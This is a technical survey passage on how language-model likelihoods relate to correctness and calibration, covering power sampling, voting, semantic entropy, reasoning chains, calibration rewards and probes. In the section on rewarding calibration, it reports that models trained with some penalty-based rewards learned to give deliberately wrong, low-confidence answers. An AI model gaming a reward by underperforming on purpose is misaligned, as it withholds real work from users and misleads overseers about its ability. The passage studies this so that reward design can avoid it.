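Like Z(x) in the formula for preference training, Z_α(x) is impractical to compute. Karan and Du's program therefore starts with a draft, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' likelihoods, each raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the program is to propose each version. The program works through the response in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites per block. On MATH500, it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

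The table gives their results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, in percent correct. The last row shows the same model after reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

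Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming, although low temperature alone gave more than half of its improvement over ordinary sampling. Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason better than ordinary sampling suggests, which seems right because power sampling doesn't use an answer key. The results are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning merely makes a model's likely responses more likely, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling was compared with a weak baseline there.

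Karan and Du also note that maximizing likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. They got the highest accuracy at α = 4, and accuracy changed little for values above 2.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) questions whether these programs sample from the power distribution at all. It examines several of them, including the faster method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops many candidate responses in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. In one run with 64 candidates, the final responses had only six distinct beginnings. The likelihoods of the method's responses also barely changed with α, although they should rise as α grows.

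Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with simpler selection by likelihood. In their resampling method, a model writes 16 responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens the program copies the four most likely partial responses and drops the rest. They also trained models towards the power distribution, using the original model's log-likelihood as the reward. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500 with α = 4.

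| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N by sum | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N by per-token average | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Training towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

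Best-of-N with resampling achieved most or all of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling, so the gain seems to come from selecting likely beginnings rather than from matching the power distribution. On GPQA, however, resampling did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models.

Training gave the instruct model the best scores on both tests, including 41.0% on GPQA compared with 35.9% for ordinary sampling. Training failed for the base model because its responses became far too short. The power distribution favors short responses, much as exact search in translation favored empty ones. Talwar and colleagues point out that the sampling programs avoid this problem only because they don't reach the power distribution. So selecting the more likely of several plausible solutions can improve accuracy even when the most likely responses overall are useless.

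### Voting, with and without weights

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times, and a program picks the most common final answer. An answer's share of the votes estimates the total probability of all responses that end in it, however they are worded. The program can count the votes because final answers are usually short enough to match automatically.

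Voting often beats picking the most likely response. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compares the two using Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Picking the most likely response gave 25.0% accuracy, voting gave 52.8%, and taking the most probable token at each step, which requires only one response, gave 65.0%. Picking by the per-token average gave 24.9%, so a bias towards short responses can't be the only problem. For Llama 3.2 3B the difference was much smaller, with 74.3% for the most likely response and 78.0% for voting. On a test of formal logic, that model scored 33.3% with the most likely response and only 16.1% with voting.

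Giving likely responses more weight in the vote counts their probability twice, because the model already writes them more often. If a program samples at a temperature of 1 and weights each vote by the response's probability, an answer's expected total is proportional to the sum of its responses' squared probabilities. This amounts to an ordinary vote among responses from power sampling with α = 2. In the earlier example, if both "Substitute" responses end in the same answer, that answer wins an ordinary vote by 56% to 44% on average but loses the weighted vote.

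Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by probability often did worse than ordinary voting for the Qwen3 models, which fits the lack of a consistent correlation within questions. Ordinary voting among responses from power sampling mostly improved accuracy on MATH500 but tended to reduce it on GPQA and MMLU.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had more success with nine instruction-tuned models and four tests of math and reasoning. They used the per-token average as a measure of confidence, and used a tenth of the data to tune how strongly it affected the votes. With ten responses per question, the weighted vote improved accuracy by a relative 0.8% over the ordinary vote. Weighting by P(True) instead improved it by 1.1%.

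They also took pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often each score was higher for the right one. The probability of the response was higher 59.0% of the time and P(True) 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The model's judgment of a response was therefore a slightly better guide to correctness than its likelihood, but neither was good. The 59.0% is less discouraging than Zenn and Geiping's correlations around zero, perhaps because two of the four tests were in mathematics, where Zenn and Geiping also found positive results.

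Althoubi tested seven kinds of weighted voting with eight models and five tests, 280 combinations in all. None was significantly better than an ordinary vote after he corrected for the number of comparisons. With eight responses per question, weighting changed the outcome 1.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those cases. This doesn't contradict Taubenfeld and colleagues, since a gain of about 1% is too small to detect reliably in a single combination with a few hundred questions.

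Ordinary voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning reasoning on made wrong answers to the same problem agree more often. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, two wrong answers agreed 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so voting was not less useful overall. But when a model does make a mistake with reasoning on, its wrong answer is more likely to have a high total probability.

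### Discarding unlikely responses

Likelihood may still help to rule out bad responses. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) classified responses as correct if their log-probability was above a cut-off, and measured the accuracy of this rule. Accuracy improved quickly as they raised the cut-off to −2.5, then leveled off, and fell clearly once the cut-off exceeded −1, because the rule then rejected many correct responses. They recommend setting a minimum likelihood rather than maximizing it.

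The fall at high cut-offs can happen even when the most likely responses are no worse than the others. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are very unlikely and only one of those is right, while 60 of the other 90 are right, with no relationship between likelihood and correctness among those 90. Accepting all 100 is the correct decision for 61 of them. Rejecting the ten unlikely responses raises the number of correct decisions to 69. If a stricter cut-off also rejects half of the other 90, the number falls to 54, because the additional rejections include 30 right responses and only 15 wrong ones.

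Choosing only the most likely responses can also leave too little variety. When Shi and colleagues kept the 25 most likely of 100 responses to each problem, at least one correct response remained for about 92% of problems. Grouping the responses by meaning and choosing some of the 25 from each group raised this to as much as 95%. Their own method therefore sets a minimum likelihood and then looks for responses that differ in meaning.

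## Calibration of wordings and of meanings

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 20% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time. No single response has a probability above 40%, but the model names Paris 75% of the time. Only the 75% could be its confidence in the answer, because the 40% also depends on how the model splits probability among wordings.

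Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning c as the sum over all the strings s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all strings s with meaning c

Majority voting estimates the same sum by counting final answers, but it only requires that the right answer get the most votes, while calibration requires the sum itself to be accurate.

In the idealised speaker's formula, V × S, adding up the wordings of an answer removes the part of S that comes from choosing among them. If a question has only one right answer, the total equals V, because the speaker always gives that answer in some wording when it takes it to be right. The total can still be far below V when several different answers are right. For example, helium and oganesson are both noble gases but differ in meaning, so a speaker asked to name a noble gas remains unlikely to say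 oganesson, even with all its wordings counted.

### Lettered options and P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, listed the answer options in the prompt and gave each a letter, so that different wordings of the same answer would not compete for probability. They did not expect calibration without visible options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would compete. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mainly on BIG Bench, a large collection of tests. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt.

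A model can make a calibrated choice among listed options without judging each one separately. In one experiment, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, giving probabilities that were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

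They then gave models the harder task of judging their own answers, which is where P(True) comes from. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated but improved its ranking of right and wrong answers much less. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. The five answers show the model roughly how often it produces each meaning, so its verdict can reflect the same information as the total probability.

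### Semantic entropy

For open-ended questions, Kuhn and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sample several answers and use a smaller language model to group those that imply each other in the context of the question. They then compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities P(c), −Σ P(c) log P(c), which is zero when every answer means the same thing. In their example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each string counts separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one.

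*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to predict which answers were wrong. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its AUROC was 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy over exact wordings and 69.8% for P(True). The measure catches errors that change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is low even though the answer is wrong. The grouping can also go wrong, as when the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

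Semantic entropy shows which questions the model is more likely to get wrong, but not how often it will be right at a given entropy, such as 0.33.

### A definition of calibration for meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the total probability a language model gives a meaning matches how often that meaning is correct. A function B sorts every possible response to a question into a class, and adding up the probabilities in each class turns the model into a classifier. If B sorts by meaning, the three responses about Paris go into one class, and the probability of the most likely class is the model's semantic confidence.

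A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level c,

P(the most likely class is correct | semantic confidence = c) = c

For example, among questions where a calibrated model has a semantic confidence of 0.7, its most likely answer must be right 70% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the model divides the remaining 30% of its probability among other answers. Calibration also depends on B, so a model can be calibrated about meanings but badly calibrated about exact wordings, or the other way round.

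### Why training on text might calibrate meanings

Base-model training doesn't label which strings share a meaning, so there is no obvious reason for semantic confidence to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model with miscalibrated semantic confidence would still have an easy improvement available.

In their example, a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Suppose that on those questions it multiplied the probability of every response in the most likely class by 6/7, and that of every other response by 4/3. The total probability of the most likely class would fall to 60%, and the proportions between wordings within each class would stay the same. The training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of text that people wrote, would rise by 0.154 nats on the 60% of questions where the most likely class is right and fall by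 0.288 nats on the other 40%. Without the model learning any new facts, its average loss would fall by about 0.023 nats per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. Each adjustment adds some number τ(c) to the log-probabilities of all responses in the top class, where c is the semantic confidence, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For very small adjustments, the change in the average loss is the average of

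τ(c) × (c − accuracy at confidence c)

This is zero for every choice of τ only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. The loss is a convex function of the adjustment, so if small adjustments don't reduce it, large ones don't either.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that ordinary training has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They cite a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues that supports a similar claim for somewhat idealised training. The assumption is fairly modest, since it requires only that no simple correction would improve the model, not that the model be the best possible predictor of text.

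A model can change the probability of a class of responses only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose a response that opens with "Paris" always belongs to the top class, while one that opens with "It's" belongs to it half the time. Lowering the top class from 70% to 60% multiplies the probability of responses in it by 6/7 and raises the rest from 30% to 40%, a factor of 4/3. The model must therefore multiply the probability of "Paris" by 6/7, or 0.86, and the probability of "It's" by the average of the two factors, or 1.10. To make the right change to the first token, the model needs to estimate how likely each opening is to lead to a response in the top class.

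Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute this estimate at every point in the response, a small additional circuit can make the adjustment. This shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it. The complete argument is a conjecture with one proved step and partial support for the others. The conjecture implies that a base model will be calibrated about meanings if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

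That condition is plausible for a short trivia question, however the answer is phrased. It usually fails when the model has to work through a math problem, because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet. The argument also doesn't cover models trained by reinforcement learning or DPO, because those methods minimise a different loss.

### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of math problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for math only, after a chain of reasoning. They sampled 50 responses to each question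 at a temperature of 1. They compared the final answers to math problems as strings. For most other responses, they had a language model extract the answers and group those with the same meaning.

| Model | Short answer or one sentence | After a chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Reliably calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

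Only base models that answered briefly or in one sentence were reliably calibrated. Among these, calibration did not improve with size or accuracy. On math problems, the same base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but miscalibrated when they reasoned first, so the subject matter did not cause the miscalibration.

The underconfidence comes from voting. Suppose 30 of 50 chains end in the answer 72 and the other 20 end in various wrong answers. The semantic confidence in 72 is 60%, which is too low if the most common answer to such problems is nearly always right.

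Two further experiments test the proposed mechanism. The first compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as base-model training, but the comparison covers only one model family. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of answers on GSM8K, with each of the three answer styles. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for the reasoning chains and for the smallest model's full sentences. However, there were only 15 cases, and they differed mostly in whether the model reasoned, so something else about reasoning could explain the pattern.

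The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text and that the same answers count as correct in both. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because predicting what people write on those topics means predicting their mistakes. Their experiments compare semantic confidence with the truth and don't ask the models for verdicts, so calibration about meanings doesn't by itself show that a model that gives an answer 75% of the time would also endorse it 75% of the time.

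### One chain of reasoning and all chains

A model that reasons before answering has at least two probabilities for the same answer. One is the probability after a particular chain, and the other is the average over all the chains the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains conclude that the answer is 72 and 40% conclude that it is 68. Once a chain reaches a conclusion, the model states it as the final answer with probability 0.99. The overall probability of 72 is about 0.6, but the final answer in any single response has a probability of 0.99 given its chain, even if that answer is 68.

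*PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among chains, adds log P(chain | question) and log P(answer | question, chain) for a single response, which gives the sequence log-likelihood of the chain and answer together. In the example, the answer contributes only −0.01 nats. A chain of 300 tokens that averages −0.3 nats per token contributes −90, so nearly all of the sum reflects how predictable the chain's wording is.

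*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. It compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering directly, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason. The table shows results on MathVista, a test of visual math problems, using the scale on which discarding answers at random gets 0 and discarding all the wrong ones first gets 1.

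| Measure of confidence | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 70% when it was prompted to reason, and to 80% when it was trained to. But the probability of its answer became a worse guide to whether the answer was right, and in the trained version it was useless. Agreement among samples, which estimates the answer's probability over all chains of reasoning, became a much better guide. The exception was a test of recognizing cat and dog breeds, where agreement became a worse guide and reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

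Welch and colleagues, like Althoubi, attribute the decline to the model settling on an answer while it reasons. If this raised all probabilities equally, their order would stay the same. But the increase depends on how strongly the reasoning points to one answer, and it can point just as strongly to a wrong one.

To test this, they took 3,900 answers to another set of image questions, blanked out every mention of the answer in the chain, and recomputed the answer's probability. The probability's score on the same scale rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Blanking out random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The result was less clear on MathVista, where blanking out random tokens did a lot of damage, perhaps because it broke up the calculations.

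A model can also state its confidence after reasoning, and this stated confidence can behave differently from both probabilities. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than that of comparable models without reasoning. It attributes the improvement to models adjusting their confidence as they reason. By contrast, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that on questions designed to mislead small models, more reasoning raised their confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. The paper doesn't present this as a general law, and the two results may reflect different models and questions.

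### Why ranking can survive miscalibration

A model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 100%, but every answer it gives a probability of 0.8 is wrong. Conversely, a model that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50%.

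Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice tests, using the probability of the letter each model chose as its confidence. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not significantly better calibrated. But their probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, had an AUROC of 85.5%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the AUROC compares answers to different questions, not several answers to the same question.

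Rewarding correct answers helps explain why post-training produces overconfidence. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model can't tell these questions apart. A calibrated model that chooses A 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. One that always chooses A gets 0.60. *SanSi* (2026) concludes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one trains the model's choice of answer but not the probability it assigns to that answer.

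A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this effect but does not eliminate it. Under the formula for the optimal policy in preference training, with β at 0.1, the difference of 0.2 in expected reward multiplies the odds of A by e², or 7.4, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. On questions where A is right 80% of the time, the same training raises its probability from 80% to 99.9%. Both probabilities are far too high, but the answer that is more likely to be right still has the higher one.

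If post-training mainly stretches probabilities in this way, a single correction should undo most of the damage. Kadavath and colleagues studied a model trained on human preferences that looked very badly calibrated, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a choice between two options, changing the temperature never changes how answers rank by confidence. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change wouldn't repair.

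Post-training does not always preserve ranking, and the result can depend on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same math problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, one was trained by reinforcement learning on whether its answers were right, and one learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on the copy's own attempts (distillation). Confidence here means how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens, which is related to likelihood but doesn't depend on which token the model picks.

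| Training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy of an ordinary vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 53% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 64% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model started out more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Yet it was the only model whose average confidence over a whole chain clearly helped to choose between chains. Much of that gain came from two competition papers of 30 problems each, so its size is uncertain. Averages also hide changes within a chain. After distillation, early confidence was useful, but later in the chain the model could be more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

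### Rewarding calibration

If rewarding only correct answers encourages overconfidence, developers can reward calibration as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

a − (q − a)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

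Some penalties for miscalibration can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than a real attempt. For example, the Brier score could be replaced with the logarithmic penalty, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then receives at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero receives about 0. Tripling the Brier score has the same effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem and reports that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly with low confidence.

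Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and they removed some of those passages. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The last column covers six tests unlike the training questions.

| Training and measure of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Error on other tests |
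|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, probability of answer | 63.0% | 72% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 69% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward made stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of right answers. On unfamiliar tests the calibration error was still 0.21, so the model had learned only part of a general skill. The third row shows how far calibration and ranking can diverge. An error of 0.36 with an accuracy of 63% implies that the model gave its answers an average probability of about 99%, yet those probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the specially trained confidence did.

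This reward trains the number a model states, not the likelihood of its response. *SanSi*, whose model chooses from a fixed list of options, trains the probability of the chosen option by subtracting it from the reward. If the model already gave an option a high probability, it gets a smaller reward when that option is right and a larger penalty when it is wrong. On average, this training lowers the Brier score, so if an option is right 60% of the time, the model moves towards giving it a probability of 60% instead of 100%. In three pairs of runs, the calibration error was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training. For open-ended responses, the same method would require the total probability of every wording with the same meaning, which is much harder to compute than the probability of one option.

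Newer methods also train confidence at more than one point. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to state one confidence before reasoning, with how often its attempts at the question succeed as the target, and another afterwards, with whether its particular answer is right as the target. If 72 is correct in the earlier example, a calibrated model should state about 60% before reasoning. If its chain then ends in 68 and something in the chain reveals the mistake, it should state much less than the 0.99 it gives to the tokens of its answer.

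## Answers a model can recognize but rarely produces

A language model may accept an answer as true even though it almost never writes that answer, so a low likelihood doesn't always mean that the model disapproves. A model may also write an answer and then reject it as false, but this is less of a problem for anyone who treats low likelihood as disapproval.

### Contradicting one's own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models contradict themselves this way. For some tasks, they asked the model for both right and wrong answers and checked whether it later told them apart. For others, the model had to pick its own preferred text from two shown in random order. They used these tests because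 a model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score if they only counted how often it approved its own answers. Guessing would score 50% on both kinds of task.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting a text in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number to balance an equation | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
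| Writing in keeping with a persona | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |

GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, though not every inconsistency means that the model rejected its own answer. In one example, a model was told to write as an advocate of gun control but defended the right to bear arms. Its validator correctly attributed the text to a supporter of gun rights, and this counted as inconsistent. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on cases where its answers and verdicts agreed, its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%. Its answers and verdicts also became more accurate, although the training used no correctness labels.

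*RankAlign* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) extends the comparison to answers the model would not normally write by correlating the generator and validator log-odds over all the candidate answers in a dataset. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.58 for synonyms, lower than the 0.76 already mentioned for categories. In two datasets that contained only correct answers, it was 0.19 for trivia questions and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage. In one case, the model answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it gave "mammal" a much lower probability after "A poodle is a kind of" than it gave the answers to other questions that it affirmed as strongly.

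A model's likelihoods and judgments can be weakly correlated among correct answers without contradicting each other. In the last-word task, Gemma accepted 91% of the correct words, and 99% of them were among its hundred most likely next tokens. When nearly every answer scores well on both measures, the remaining differences may mostly reflect how common each word is.

Training can also raise the correlation between a model's likelihoods and its verdicts without improving its answers. The best-performing version of *RankAlign* trained the model's verdicts to follow the ranking of its likelihoods. On trivia questions, this raised Gemma's correlation from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%. The share of correct answers whose first token was among the model's hundred most likely fell from 89% to 45%.

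### A thousand answers to each question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. This is close to an AUROC calculated separately for each question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot inflate it. The result depends on the scoring method. They said a model has hidden knowledge when a score based on its internal states does better than any score based on its output probabilities.

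The study used about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, each model generated one answer by picking the most probable token at every step and another 1,000 by sampling at temperature 1. A larger model compared each answer with a reference answer, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was not among the generated answers, they added it to the candidates.

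They compared four scores:

- the likelihood of the whole answer
- the per-token average, converted back to a probability
- P(True)
- the output of a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the network's internal state after the question and answer and estimates whether the answer is correct.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, chosen so that they would not reveal the test answers. The model's top answer was right for every one of them, and the researchers paired it with a wrong answer sampled from the same model. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, most of the wrong answers would have come from those questions, and the probe might have learned to recognize which questions the model can answer rather than which answers are correct.

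P(True) beat both likelihood scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. The probe beat the best of the other scores every time, by 40% on average. Its advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

### The maker of the Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores for six candidate answers.

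| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Per-token average | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
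| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Likelihood ranks "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers but puts the other correct answer, "Volvo Buses", last. The per-token average does worse because it ranks the incorrect "BMW Group" above "Volvo". The scores are consistent with "BMW Group" having three tokens and "Volvo" two, so this looks like another case of averaging favoring the longer answer.

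P(True) moves "Volvo Buses" from last place to a tie for first with "BMW Group", and the tie counts as a miss. But it also gives "BMW" 94%. If asked about each answer separately, the model would accept four, two of which are wrong.

For this question, the probe ranks every pair correctly, but its highest value is 0.465. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore reject all six answers.

### Ranked first, never written

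Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although it did write "Volvo". For 56% of the questions, it produced no correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. They also give a figure of 7.2% for questions where the probe ranked every pair correctly, no sampled answer was correct in any wording, and the reference answer had a likelihood below 0.01.

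That limit on likelihood should rule out very few questions, because an answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000. Most of the difference between the two figures therefore probably comes from questions where the model had produced another correct wording, as with "Volvo".

The 7.2% matter because competition between wordings cannot explain them. Even if the correct wordings had a combined probability of only 0.3%, at least one would appear in 1,000 samples 95% of the time. If a question has only one right answer, the idealised speaker from the earlier sections would have to be almost certain that this answer was wrong to leave it out of all 1,000 samples. If the probe measures the model's own view, these models do not behave like that speaker.

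This hidden knowledge is hard to use. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer to 21.2% of the questions, averaged over the three models. Choosing the most likely of the 1,000 samples gave 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score gave 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

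### What a probe can show

The strongest evidence that the probe detects information in the model is that its training questions did not contain the test facts, such as who makes the Volvo B58. The probe also did more than measure likelihood, or it would have ranked "BMW" first. Its success is very unlikely to be luck, since the questions about marriages averaged more than 200 different wrong answers each.

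However, the probe may have benefited from the form of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues kept a training question only if the model's top answer matched the reference answer exactly, so all the correct examples were written the way the dataset writes names. The reference answers they added to the test candidates were written that way too. A probe that learned to prefer that form would have some advantage even without better information about the facts.

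The comparison also favored the probe, which learned from 2,000 labelled pairs, while P(True) came from one prompt without any examples. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three external scores.

Even a fair comparison would not show that the probe measures endorsement. The probe finds the combination of internal signals that best predicts the researchers' labels, which may not be the one the model uses when asked for a verdict. For "BMW", the model's verdict was 94% yes, while the probe's estimate was 2%. The probe shows that information about the right answer can be extracted from the network, but P(True) is closer to the model's own verdict.

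*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained a probe to predict Qwen 2.5 7B's verdict when it checked 1,452 of its own wrong answers. The probe scored 0.92, while a formula that combined the answer's log-probability with the model's stated confidence scored 0.65. A model's verdict therefore seems to depend on internal information that its likelihoods don't reveal.
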